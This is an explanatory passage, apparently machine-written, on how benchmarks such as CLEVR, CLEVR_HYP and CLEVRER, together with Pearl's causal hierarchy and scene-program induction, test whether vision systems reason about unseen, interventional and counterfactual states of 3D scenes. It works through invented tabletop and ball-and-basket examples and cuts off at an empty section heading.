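# Reasoning about what a 3D scene does not show: program induction and counterfactual questions as tests of machine understanding

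## Questions a picture answers and questions it does not

In visual question answering, a computer vision task, a system must answer a question in ordinary language about an image or short video. Researchers use large sets of such questions, called benchmarks, to measure how well machines see and reason. In most early benchmarks, the picture contained everything needed to answer the questions. Later ones added questions about things out of view, what happens next, and what would have happened had the scene been different. Answering these takes some knowledge of how the scene came to look as it does and how the things in it behave, so researchers use them to test whether a machine understands a scene or only recognises its contents.

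A small invented scene makes the difference concrete. A fixed camera films a tabletop for two seconds. Along the back runs a row of small green cubes, 10 cm apart. A tall yellow box blocks the view of the middle of the row, so that two cubes show on its left and two on its right, with a 20 cm gap between the inner ones. Nearer the camera a blue ball rolls in from the left, hits a grey cylinder and stops. The cylinder slides off toward a red cube on the right and is still moving when the clip ends. Here are five things one might ask:

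- How many green cubes are in view?
- What stands behind the yellow box?
- Will the cylinder touch the red cube?
- If someone painted the red cube blue, how many blue things would there be?
- Would the ball have reached the red cube if the cylinder had not been there?

How many green cubes there are is a *descriptive question*, which anyone can answer by looking at the images. A *scene state* lists every object at one moment of the clip, with its position, attributes (colour, shape, size, material) and motion. The visible part of that list is enough to count the green cubes. The other questions concern *unobserved states*, which are scene states that no frame shows. The thing behind the box is out of sight, the cylinder has not yet come to rest, and the repainted cube and the table without a cylinder belong to altered versions of the scene.

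Painting the cube and removing the cylinder are both *interventions*, in which someone directly sets one part of the scene and whatever depends on it changes accordingly. The paint question is a *hypothetical edit*, an imagined change to an otherwise static scene. The question about the ball is a *counterfactual question*, about how a particular observed case would have gone if something in it had been different. The answer depends partly on what the ball actually did in the clip.

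### CLEVR, a test of what is in view

The best-known test made up purely of descriptive questions is *CLEVR*. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) built it because systems could often guess the answers in earlier benchmarks. If people mostly ask what covers the ground when the ground is white, a system can answer "snow" without looking at the photograph and usually be right. To prevent this, they used software to generate 100,000 images and nearly a million questions about them. Each image contains three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders, in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. The software places the objects at random and checks that each one is at least partly visible before rendering the image.

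Since the software starts from a list of objects and draws the picture from it, an exact scene state exists for every image. In a list from *Learning by Asking Questions* (2017), for instance, one entry is a large purple sphere with its centre at the coordinates (−2.36, −2.57, 0.70). Each question also has an exact form, a *question program*: a chain of operations, such as filter and count, to run on the scene state. Take an example from Johnson and colleagues, an image with a large brown cube at the back, a grey cylinder in the middle and a small brown cube in front. The question is "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?", and its program reads, from the inside out:

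`query_color(unique(filter_shape(cube, relate(behind, unique(filter_shape(cylinder, scene()))))))`

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| scene | large cube, cylinder, small cube |
| filter_shape: cylinder | cylinder |
| unique (check that exactly one is left) | cylinder |
| relate: behind | large cube |
| filter_shape: cube | large cube |
| unique | large cube |
| query_color | brown |

Even "behind" has a computable meaning. One object is behind another if it lies further along the camera's line of sight, projected onto the ground. To make a question, the generator picks one of 90 templates, fills in the blanks, runs the program and stores the result as the correct answer, so nobody has to judge it. Johnson and colleagues describe the information in each image as "complete and exclusive", which means outside knowledge doesn't help.

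Even in this controlled world, a system can sometimes take a *shortcut*, reaching the right answer without the reasoning that the question is meant to test. Both cubes in the example are brown, so a system that ignored the cylinder and reported the colour of any cube would be right. Johnson and colleagues measured how common such cases were by cutting each program down to the shortest one that still gave the same answer. On questions about an object's attributes, the error rate of every network they tried rose with the length of the shortened program, while the length of the original made no visible difference. In another experiment, they trained networks on images where cubes came in four of the colours and cylinders in the other four, then tested them with the palettes swapped. The best network's accuracy on questions about the colour of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% to 51%.

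Systems that used question programs soon did much better. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, used two neural networks. A program generator translates the question into a question program. An execution engine, which has a small network for each operation, connects these networks in the program's order and runs them on features of the image. After training on the correct programs for all 700,000 training questions, the system, IEP, answered 96.9% of the test questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for crowd workers. Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, replaced the small networks with ordinary Python functions. These functions run on a scene list, which other networks first produce from the image by finding each object's outline, attributes and 3D position. Their system, NS-VQA, reached 99.8% after training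 on only 270 example programs and then practising with rewards for right answers.

The comparison between the two systems now matters more than their scores. Trained on 9,000 example programs, IEP answered 88.6% of the questions correctly, but Yi and colleagues found that it recovered only about half of the question programs. It tended to produce long, wrong programs that happened to give the right answer, a flaw that can't be detected from the answers alone.

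Maetschke, Martinez Iraola and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding in Artificial Intelligence*, define understanding as knowing why or how something happens or works. They consider CLEVR solved beyond human level but narrow, with few objects and a small, fixed set of properties. By their definition, even a perfect score is weak evidence of understanding, since nothing happens in a CLEVR image. The same caution applies to *vision-language models* (VLMs), which people now mostly use to answer such questions. These are neural networks trained on images and text that answer questions about images in words. They need not build a scene list or a question program that anyone could inspect.

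### Two things that go by the name of program

A question program represents the question. The literature also uses "program" for a short piece of code that generates the scene's layout or motion. The two are easy to confuse, and a system can have the first without the second. NS-VQA, for example, has a question program and a list of objects, but nothing in it explains why the objects are where they are.

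For the tabletop, a *scene program* for the back row might be:

```
for i in 0, 1, 2, 3, 4:
    place a green cube at x = 10 * i cm
```

Finding such code from the picture is *program induction*, which means inferring a program that would have produced the observed data. *Program-Guided Image Manipulators* (2019) describes a system that does this for photographs with repeated objects. The system takes the centres of the objects and searches through combinations of loops, conditions and draw commands for the simplest program that reproduces the pattern. The general reason for using code, given in *The Scene Language* (2024), is that a program can express repetition, hierarchy and the relations between parts.

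Asked how many cubes are in the row, a system in the style of NS-VQA lists the four it detects, runs filter and count without error, and returns four. The scene program puts a fifth cube at 20 cm, right behind the yellow box. A program that skipped that position would fit the frames just as well, but it would need an extra condition, so a search for the simplest program rejects it. The inference could be wrong, since someone may have removed the middle cube, but it gives an answer, with a reason, about a place no camera saw. CLEVR can't test for this ability because its objects stand at random positions, so there is usually no pattern for a scene program to capture.

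Other kinds of background knowledge can also fill in what is out of sight. Abraham, Alirezaie and De Raedt (2024), in *CLEVR-POC*, generated CLEVR-style scenes that obey stated rules, removed one object from each, and asked about the missing object. For example, if all cups are red, green or blue, only one is green, and the green one is in view, then a hidden cup is red or blue. The correct answer includes every value the rules still allow. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, got about 46% of these questions right, and did far better when combined with a vision network and a logic solver.

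Questions about hypothetical edits need even simpler methods. *CLEVR_HYP* (Sampat, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) pairs CLEVR-style images with an action described in words, such as painting a small green ball cyan, and a question about the result. The action is a small program that adds, removes, changes or moves entries in the scene list, and the question program then runs on the updated list. The task involves no physics, since any object can rest on any other regardless of size or shape. People answered 98.4% of a sample of the questions correctly.

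When objects move, editing the list is only the first step. Removing the cylinder from the table changes all of the ball's later positions, which have to be computed by a *simulator*, a hand-written or learned component that derives the next scene state from the present one. CLEVRER, a video successor to CLEVR with colliding objects, tests this kind of prediction directly.

### Seeing, intervening, imagining

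The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018), each level has its own symbol and needs information that the levels below it do not supply.

| Level | Symbol | Pearl's example | On the tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing (association) | P(y \| x) | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? | What stands behind the box? Will the cylinder touch the red cube? |
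| Intervening | P(y \| do(x), z) | What if I take aspirin, will my headache be cured? | If a ball starts out on a table like this with no cylinder, will it reach the cube? |
| Imagining (counterfactual) | P(y<sub>x</sub> \| x′, y′) | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | Would this ball have reached the cube without the cylinder? |

The notation do(x) means that someone sets X to the value x rather than observing that X has that value. The last expression is the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. Predicting the future belongs to the lowest level because it doesn't involve changing anything.

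The two questions about a ball and a missing cylinder sound nearly alike but can have very different answers. Suppose the ball starts at 40 cm per second, 95 cm from the red cube. Half of all such tables are fast and slow a ball by 5 cm per second every second. The other half are slow and slow it by 10, but the two kinds look identical. A ball with starting speed v and slowing rate a rolls v²/(2a) before it stops, which is 160 cm on a fast table and 80 cm on a slow one. With the cylinder gone, the ball reaches the cube only on a fast table, so the answer to the interventional question is a probability of one half.

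The counterfactual question comes with a clip, in which the ball has slowed to 30 cm per second after one second, just as it meets the cylinder. Friction on this table is high enough that the ball would have stopped at 80 cm without the cylinder, 15 cm short, so the answer is no.

Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, describes the procedure behind this in three steps. The model consists of equations for the quantities of interest and background conditions u that it does not explain. In this case, u is the table's slowing rate.

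1. *Abduction*: use the evidence e from the observed case to update the probabilities of the background conditions, from P(u) to P(u | e). The clip shifts all the weight onto the slow table.
2. *Action*: replace the equation for the thing to be changed with the imagined value, and leave the other equations alone. The cylinder goes.
3. *Prediction*: compute the outcome in the changed model, with the updated background conditions.

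In a formula, with square brackets that equal 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise:

$$P(Y_x = y \mid e) = \sum_u P(u \mid e)\,[\,Y_x(u) = y\,]$$

Replacing P(u | e) with P(u) gives the interventional answer, which is one half in the example. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) states that the procedure answers observational questions when the action step is left out, and interventional questions when the action step is kept but abduction is left out.

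Many benchmarks described as "counterfactual" also leave out the abduction step. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) name ten works on language models with this problem, including one of Vashishtha's own, and concede that many of the ten never meant the word in its causal sense. Their own test uses short pieces of code. One function draws a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8. If the input x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. If x is larger, it returns x + r when r is below 5 and r times x otherwise. The model is told that the input 10 gave −5 and asked what 20 would have given in the same run. It has to work back to r = 5 before it can work forward to 100. The interventional version of the problem states the value of r. The accuracy of strong 2025 models such as o4-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet was 25 to 40% lower on the counterfactual version than on the interventional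 version of the same problems.

If nothing relevant is hidden, there is nothing to abduce, and the two kinds of question have the same answer. This is true of a CLEVR_HYP image, so the label would do little harm there. It does harm when the observed case contains information that the system never receives. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, found this problem in *world models* for driving, which are networks trained to generate how a scene looks after time passes or an action is taken. Developers had presented several of these models as capable of counterfactual prediction. In one case, a car approaches an intersection, and a red car then comes out of a side street. The counterfactual question is what the camera would have recorded if the driver had accelerated. The usual method gives the model the frames from before the red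 car appeared, plus the new trajectory, and the model generates a video in which the red car doesn't come out. Zhang and colleagues checked this in a driving simulator, which can rerun the same episode with a different action while the other traffic keeps its original course. The red car still came out in the rerun. When they transferred what the original recording showed into the new camera view and had the model fill in the rest, without retraining, much of the missing traffic reappeared.

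## Why observations alone do not settle a what-if question

In the tabletop example, the answer about the ball depended on an equation for how rolling balls slow down. For some what-if questions, counting how often the ball reaches the cube can't replace such an equation, no matter how many tables we film, and even if we also run experiments on them.

### Two models that fit the same data

Suppose a machine throws a ball at a basket. Before each throw, someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether a block stands in front of the machine. X is 1 if the block is there and 0 if it isn't. Y is 1 if the ball reaches the basket and 0 if it misses. The machine's aim also varies: U is 1 for a good throw and 0 for a bad one, with equal chances. The record of each throw contains only X and Y, so U stays hidden. Here are two models of what happens:

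- Model A: Y = U. The block is too low to touch the ball, so only the aim matters.
- Model B: Y = X XOR U, where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. The block is in the ball's path, where it stops the good throws and bounces the bad ones into the basket.

| X (block) | U (aim) | Y in Model A | Y in Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

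All four rows are equally likely, so under either model each combination of X and Y makes up a quarter of the record. Experiments don't help. If a researcher puts the block in place for every throw, half the balls go in, and if the researcher takes it away, half of them still do:

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = P(Y=1 \mid do(X=0)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This is because the block does nothing under Model A, while under Model B it makes some throws fail that would have succeeded and an equal number succeed that would have failed.

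On one throw, the block was there and the ball went in, so X = 1 and Y = 1. Would the ball have gone in without the block? Abduction, action and prediction give a definite answer under each model. Under Model A, Y = 1 means U = 1, so the throw was good and without the block Y would still be 1. Under Model B, 1 = 1 XOR U means U = 0, so the throw was bad and went in only because of the block. Without the block, Y would be 0 XOR 0 = 0.

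$$P_A(Y_{X=0}=1 \mid X=1, Y=1) = 1 \qquad P_B(Y_{X=0}=1 \mid X=1, Y=1) = 0$$

Every value in between is possible too. If Model A holds on a random fraction q of the throws and Model B on the rest, the data look the same as before and the answer is q.

The data can sometimes narrow the answer. Suppose 90% of balls went in with the block and 90% went in without it. Then 10% missed in each condition, so at least 80% of throws would have gone in both with and without the block. Of the throws that went in with the block, at least 80 out of 90, or 89%, would also have gone in without it.

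### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses essentially the same pair of models, with a medical treatment in place of the block. The models differ on whether a patient who took the treatment and died would have lived without it, yet a perfect randomised trial would give the same results under both.

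Another of their examples shows a gap one level lower, between observing and experimenting. Doctors give a drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure, who all have a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. In the records, 74% of the people who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. But if everyone took it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did.

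Their *causal hierarchy theorem* is that gaps like these are the normal case. As in Pearl's three-step procedure, a model consists of equations and background conditions. Number the levels of seeing, intervening and imagining 1, 2 and 3. Write M ∼<sub>i</sub> M′ if two models of the same observed quantities agree on every probability at level i. For the ball and basket, A ∼<sub>1</sub> B and A ∼<sub>2</sub> B hold, but A ∼<sub>3</sub> B does not. Level j *collapses* to a lower level i, for a model M\*, if agreement at level i guarantees agreement at level j:

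$$M^* \sim_i M \;\Rightarrow\; M^* \sim_j M \quad \text{for every model } M$$

According to the theorem, the models for which any level collapses form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has probability 0 of having a collapse.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove this by constructing rival models. To match a model's observations but not its experiments, they can usually make all the observed quantities depend on one hidden cause and not on each other. To match the experiments but not the counterfactuals, they take two hidden conditions that lead to different responses to some intervention and swap those responses with a small probability. This changes some individual cases but keeps the averages the same.

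This rules out any general method that correctly answers every question about interventions from observations alone, or every counterfactual question from experiments alone, no matter how much data or computing time it has. Some particular questions can still be answered. Suppose that in experiments the ball always misses with the block and always goes in without it. Then every model that fits must have Y = 1 − X whatever the hidden conditions are, and the counterfactual answer follows. Bareinboim and colleagues also warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result, since much of their field studies which added assumptions make such inferences valid.

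Observations alone are enough to learn the whole model if we assume that each quantity is a linear function of its causes plus independent noise, and that the noise doesn't follow a bell curve. Ibeling and Icard (2021) give this example in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, but they also prove that any assumption that would in general let us infer counterfactual probabilities from experimental ones is impossible to verify statistically. This holds even if we already know the order in which the quantities arise in time. Someone who prefers Model A to Model B therefore needs a reason from outside the table of results.

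More detailed intervention can settle some disagreements between models. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) considers finite, deterministic models that agree on the recorded history but disagree on what interventions would do. It measures how far one has to move from the recorded cases to resolve the disagreement. In the ball and basket example, the useful new measurement would be the aim of each throw.

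### Programs learned from statistics

Writing the model as a program doesn't avoid the problem if the program itself comes from observations. Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2023), in *Would life be more interesting if I were in AI?*, show this for ProbLog, a programming language in which logical rules hold with stated probabilities. Here are their two example programs, with the notation put into words:

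```
Program 1                         Program 2
0.5: treatment                    0.5: treatment
0.5: recovery                     0.5: recovery if not treatment
0.4: recovery if treatment        0.7: recovery if treatment
```

In Program 1, a treated patient fails to recover only if both rules fail, so the probability of recovery is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Program 2 gives 0.7 directly. An untreated patient recovers with probability 0.5 in both programs, so the two programs produce identical statistics.

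Consider whether a patient who recovered without treatment would also have recovered with it. Under Program 1 the probability is 1, because the rule behind the recovery applies to everyone. Under Program 2 that rule doesn't apply to treated patients, so the probability is 0.7. Algorithms that learn such programs search through possible rules and test statistically how well each one fits the data. Since both programs fit perfectly, statistical tests can't distinguish between them, and nobody can rely on the learned program's counterfactual answers.

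Rückschloß and Weitkämper solve this problem by restricting the language. A program may not use "not" in its conditions or contain circular rules, every rule must have a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and no two rules may have the same causes and the same effect. They prove that one can then reconstruct the program from its statistics if one also knows which quantities depend directly on which. In the medical example, the recovery rate without treatment is 0.5, so the general rule has probability 0.5. The recovery rate with treatment is 0.7, so 1 − 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.7, where p is the probability of the treatment rule. This gives p = 0.4, which is Program 1.

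The repair is reliable only if its assumption is true. If Program 2 had produced the data, the learner would still return Program 1 and answer 1, when the correct answer is 0.7. For the ball and basket, the restricted language leaves only Model A because it cannot express a block that stops a ball. Choosing the shortest program, a common rule in program induction, would also favour Model A, again without any evidence from the throws.

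The same limit applies to systems that combine such programs with neural networks. Habib, Belle and He (2026), in *DeepSWIP*, convert a network's predictions about an image, such as a 70% chance that traffic is queuing, into probabilities in a logic program, and then compute counterfactuals exactly. They note that these answers are exact only for the learned model, which may differ from the true mechanism. They also show that errors in the network's probabilities can matter more when the observed case is unusual, because the answer's sensitivity can grow in proportion to 1/P(e), where e is the evidence from that case. A network that usually picks the right label can therefore still produce bad counterfactual answers if its probabilities are inaccurate.

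### What a causal model has to be

People often say that answering what-if questions requires a causal model. On a strong reading, a system needs explicit code or equations, such as a scene program that someone could inspect and edit. On a weak reading, it needs information about the mechanism in some form, which could be spread across the weights of a neural network. Pearl's wording in the note *3 layer causal hierarchy* is compatible with the weak reading, since he writes that one can compute counterfactuals only with structural equation models "or properties of such models".

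The hierarchy theorem supports only the weak reading, since it concerns which facts determine which others, not how a system stores them. It also doesn't imply that a network trained on counterfactual questions must fail. CLEVRER's training questions come with correct answers about altered scenes, which give a network information that observations alone don't provide. The Aloe network does well on these questions without an explicit program, which counts against the strong reading but is consistent with the theorem.

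Richens and Everitt (2024) give a more surprising argument for the weak reading in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They consider an agent that makes one decision, such as classifying an image or placing a bet, and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Someone changes the world by fixing, shifting or flipping some quantity, and tells the agent what changed. The agent's *regret* is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible.

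Richens and Everitt prove that if the regret is zero under all such changes and all random mixtures of them, an outsider can recover a causal model from the agent's decisions alone. The model includes every quantity that influences the payoff, even those the agent can't observe. If the regret is small but not zero, the recovered model is approximately right. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. They also prove the converse, that a good enough causal model can be used to find decisions with low regret.

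The proof relies on the points where the agent switches decisions. Suppose a ball goes in with an unknown probability p, and the agent bets on whether it will. The experimenter announces that an assistant will catch the ball with probability q. The ball now goes in with probability (1 − q)p, so a perfect agent bets that it will go in only while that number is above one half. If the agent switches its bet at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.5/0.625, or 0.8. With a suitable series of such changes, one can work backwards through the causes one at a time.

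The theorem's conditions are demanding. The agent has to cope with changes to every quantity in its environment, although Richens and Everitt expect an agent robust to fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model. The best decision must depend on the state of the world, and the theorem excludes some finely balanced worlds in which a cause has no effect on the expected payoff. The agent's decision must not affect the quantities that determine its payoff, which rules out a robot that moves things around. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) later proved a version without that last restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

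Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that pursue goals in several steps and can observe their whole environment. From such an agent's choices between goals, one can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. If the agent can handle goals with up to n successive parts, and its chance of success is at most a fraction δ below the best possible, the error of the estimate is at most

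$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability one half, a perfect agent and n = 51, this comes to 0.1. The result doesn't extend to agents that aim only at the immediate next state. Even if they act optimally, their choices give no useful bound on these probabilities.

None of these results guarantees correct counterfactual answers. An agent could bet perfectly under every change to the block and the basket, yet behave the same way whether Model A or Model B were true. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that this limit is general. It allows the agent random choices and requires low regret only on average, and proves that the agent's behaviour still reveals approximately what each action leads to. But even perfect knowledge of what each action leads to doesn't in general determine what a different action would have led to on the same occasion,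 because that depends on how the hidden source of chance links the two outcomes. The exception is a world in which the present state and the action completely determine the next state.

A LessWrong post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, raises a different objection to Richens and Everitt. Reconstructing a causal model from an agent's decisions doesn't show that the agent uses such a model internally. The reconstructed model also depends on which quantities the questioner chooses. Asking the same person or language model about sodium intake and blood pressure, or about dietary habits and life expectancy, would give different causal graphs. The post also objects that real agents have to discover changes through their senses, while the theorem's agent is informed of them. One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that coping with an unannounced change is strictly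 harder, so an agent that can do it must have learned the causal model as well. This answers the objection about discovering changes but doesn't show that the agent uses the model internally, so the strong reading remains unsupported.

Finding out what a system uses requires looking inside it. Richens and Everitt mention a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers altered its internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when that board was unlike any in its training. This is good evidence that the network had learned a usable model without anyone programming one into it.

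An explicit causal structure can still help. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares learned models with and without a causal graph. When the models could observe everything, those without the graph did equally well in unfamiliar situations. The graph helped when part of the environment was hidden or when the layout changed. So explicit structure may be most useful for the unobserved states that what-if questions concern.

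### What known physics adds

Models A and B are indistinguishable because the record leaves out everything between the throw and the basket. A video would show the ball's path. If the ball passes over the block without touching it, a viewer can conclude that it would have gone in anyway. If it bounces off the block, the viewer can extend its earlier path to see where it was heading. Both conclusions rest on assumptions the frames don't prove: that a block affects a ball only by touching it, that an undisturbed ball follows a predictable path, and that the same laws would hold with the block gone.

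With enough assumptions of this kind, observations can determine the answer to a what-if question. Bareinboim and colleagues note that someone who knows the mechanisms, as physicists do in Newtonian mechanics, can simulate them to answer any causal question. Simulated scenes also often meet Nayebi's condition for an exception, because the state of the objects at one moment determines their state at the next. The remaining difficulty is finding the complete state, including hidden properties such as mass and friction.

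The tabletop answer depended on such assumptions. The clip shows the ball rolling only 35 cm before it hits the cylinder. To conclude that it would have stopped at 80 cm, short of the red cube, we have to assume that the rest of the table slows the ball at the same rate. This is safe in a synthetic benchmark, because the simulator that produces the correct answers applies the same rules across the whole table, but it is not guaranteed in a real room shown in a photograph.

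## Inferring a program that explains a scene

Answering a what-if question requires a model of the scene, which the examples so far have supplied. A machine that receives only a picture has to infer the model. Computer graphics computes a picture from a description of a scene's objects, lights and camera. *Inverse graphics* tries to recover the description from the picture. The idea dates from Larry Roberts's 1963 thesis on scenes made of blocks, according to *Vision-as-Inverse-Graphics Agent via Interleaved Multimodal Reasoning* (2026).

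Many different scenes can produce the same picture. A red disc could be a small ball nearby or a large one farther away, and an opaque box could hide any object that fits behind it. A method therefore needs a criterion besides matching the pixels to choose between scenes. In program induction, that criterion is usually the simplicity of the program that describes the scene.

### From picture to program

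The basic procedure has five steps, although many systems merge or skip some of them.

1. *Detect the objects.* A vision network outlines each visible object and estimates its shape, colour and position.
2. *Choose a small language.* It might have a command that draws an object, a loop, a condition, and a symmetry command that repeats objects around a centre.
3. *Search for candidates*, meaning programs in this language that might have produced the detected objects.
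4. *Render each candidate.* Run the program and draw the result from the camera's position.
5. *Score each candidate* by adding its log prior and its log likelihood:

$$\log P(\text{program} \mid \text{image}) = \log P(\text{program}) + \log P(\text{image} \mid \text{program}) + \text{constant}$$

The prior, P(program), is how probable the program was before anyone looked at the picture. The likelihood, P(image | program), measures how well the rendering matches the picture. The constant is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

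A common way to set a program's prior is to give each command in the language a probability and multiply the probabilities of the commands in the program. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (Wong, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) uses this method. Each probability is below 1, so every added command lowers the prior. Taking the negative base-2 logarithm turns the product into a sum in bits, called the program's description length, and each extra bit halves the prior.

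Searching for a program takes the most computation. With ten options at each step, there are a hundred million possible eight-step programs, even before counting the different numbers each one could use. Most of the systems below therefore train a neural network to predict good programs.

### The cylinder behind the box

Take a row of six cells that hold red and blue cylinders in alternation, starting with red. A box hides the fifth cell, so five cylinders are in view. The language charges 4 bits for a position (one of 16) and 3 bits for a colour (one of 8). Here are two programs for the row:

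```
List                      Loop
red cylinder at 1         for i in 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5:
blue cylinder at 2            place a cylinder at 1 + 1 * i
red cylinder at 3             red if i is even, blue if odd
blue cylinder at 4
blue cylinder at 6
```

| Cost in bits | List | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 5 × 4 = 20 | start 4, step 4 |
| Number of repetitions | none | 3 |
| Colours | 5 × 3 = 15 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
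| Structure (loop and alternation) | none | 5 |
| Total | 35 | 22 |

With the box in front, both programs produce exactly the same picture, so their likelihoods are equal and only the priors matter. The loop is 13 bits shorter, so the odds in its favour are 2<sup>13</sup>, or about 8,200 to 1. The loop also places a red cylinder in the fifth cell, where i is 4.

The same loop with an exception for the red cylinder is a more serious rival than a list. If an exception takes 8 bits, 5 for the condition and 3 for the cell where it applies, a loop that leaves the fifth cell empty takes 30 bits, which makes the unbroken loop 256 times as probable. Putting one of the seven other colours there takes 3 more bits. Summing over all these programs gives a probability of about 99.3% that there is a red cylinder behind the box.

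That number depends on the 8-bit penalty, which reflects an assumption about how often patterns have gaps. Suppose someone has removed a cylinder from one row in ten, and each of the six cells is equally likely to be the empty one. An intact row then has probability 9/10 and a row with a gap in the fifth cell has probability 1/60, so the odds in favor of the intact row are only 54 to 1. If somebody put the box there to cover a gap, the simplest program gives the wrong answer. CLEVR places objects at random, so such a row in one of its images would be a coincidence and would give no evidence of what is behind the box.

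Which program is shortest also depends on the language. Without a loop command, it might be the list. Preferring short programs therefore works only as well as the language matches the way such scenes actually come about. Evidence in the picture can also overrule this preference. If a cylinder in the fifth cell would stick out beyond the edge of the box, and none does, the likelihood of the unbroken loop drops to nearly zero.

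### Programs for layouts

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "scene program" in *Learning to Describe Scenes with Programs*. They used CLEVR's software to render scenes in which cubes, spheres and cylinders form patterns. Their programming language has a draw command for each shape, a loop, and a command that repeats an object around a centre. An object's position and colour depend on the loop counters, so colours can alternate or change after every few objects.

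The system works upwards from objects to groups to programs. One network outlines the objects and another estimates their attributes. A third takes one object and marks the others that belong to the same pattern. A fourth writes a short program for each group. The system then runs the result and checks whether it reproduces the detected objects. If not, it tries again, up to ten times. Its preference for patterns comes from its training scenes, which contain many of them, and not from computing a description length.

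Liu and colleagues compared this with two simpler designs and counted how often the program reproduced the scene correctly:

| Design | Objects on a grid, up to two patterns | Three patterns | Irregular positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, then groups, then programs | 96.6% | 70.0% | 97.6% |
| Objects straight to a program | 87.6% | 14.0% | 64.4% |
| Image straight to a program | 92.3% | 48.0% | 70.7% |

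None of the training scenes had three patterns, so the middle column tests whether a system can generalize beyond its training scenes. Finding the groups first makes the biggest difference there. The full system did slightly better with irregular positions than on the grid, probably because objects outside a pattern are easier to rule out when they look random.

When some objects in a scene are hidden, the system discards any outline too small to recognise, writes a program from the remaining objects, and uses that program to fill in the missing ones. In two examples, one picture showed eight objects of a stack and the other showed six, and the system found the right program for both. These are individual examples, and no success rate is reported. The programming language has no conditional statements, so it can describe a row with a gap only as a loop plus separate objects.

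Sometimes two programs fit a scene equally well. Four cubes in a square can come from a loop within a loop or from four quarter turns around a centre. When Liu and colleagues had the system try its three most likely group types instead of only the most likely one, it found both programs. Both produce the same picture, but they continue the pattern differently. A longer loop adds another row of cubes, while a fifth quarter turn returns to the first cube.

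For the test on photographs, only the vision networks were retrained, using 4,000 synthetic images and 90 photographs of LEGO blocks. The system then wrote correct programs for all 20 test photographs. Changing one loop count in a program extends the pattern it describes.

### Programs for shapes

Furniture doesn't come labelled with the programs that would generate it, so a network can't simply learn from correct examples. Tian, Luo and colleagues (2019) worked around the missing labels in *Learning to Infer and Execute 3D Shape Programs*. Programs in their language draw parts such as a leg, a top or a back, and use loops to shift or rotate copies of a part. The input is a 3D shape on a 32 × 32 × 32 grid of cubes.

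The usual way to improve a network is to measure its error and work out how a small change to each weight would reduce it. This calculation fails when a program has to be run, because a loop runs a whole number of times, which can't change by a small amount. Tian and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the neural executor, to take a program and output approximately the shape that running it would produce. The executor's output changes smoothly, so the error can be passed back through it.

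The program writer first trained on 100,000 synthetic chairs and 100,000 synthetic tables made from simple templates. It then trained on real designs from ShapeNet, a large collection of 3D models, without being given correct programs. It wrote a program, the executor turned it into a shape, and the difference between that shape and the original was used to adjust the writer.

The measure of success was overlap, the volume two shapes share divided by the volume they cover together. Practice raised the overlap from 0.487 to 0.591 for tables and from 0.422 to 0.516 for chairs. Picking the most similar shape from the training set gave 0.445 for tables and 0.389 for chairs. The method also worked on furniture missing from the first stage. For sofas, practice doubled the overlap from 0.30 to 0.60. Training on ShapeNet without the first stage failed, probably because there are too many possible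 programs, but ten simple table templates were enough to get started.

Using programs made the shapes more sensible in ways that overlap doesn't measure. Tian and colleagues counted a shape as stable if its centre of mass lay above its points of contact with the ground. By this measure, 97% of their tables were stable, compared with 37% of those from an earlier method that assembles shapes from separate blocks. A loop that draws four equal legs makes a table with one short leg unlikely.

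In another test, a separate network reconstructed furniture from photographs, often leaving out pieces, and the program writer completed the shapes by filling in their patterns. In a survey, people preferred the completed shapes in 79% of responses, but the overlap with the true shapes didn't change.

The network took 5 milliseconds to guess a program. Tian and colleagues compare this with an earlier method that took 5 to 20 minutes to find 2D drawing programs with a logic solver, on arguably easier problems.

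### Finding the camera and the pattern together

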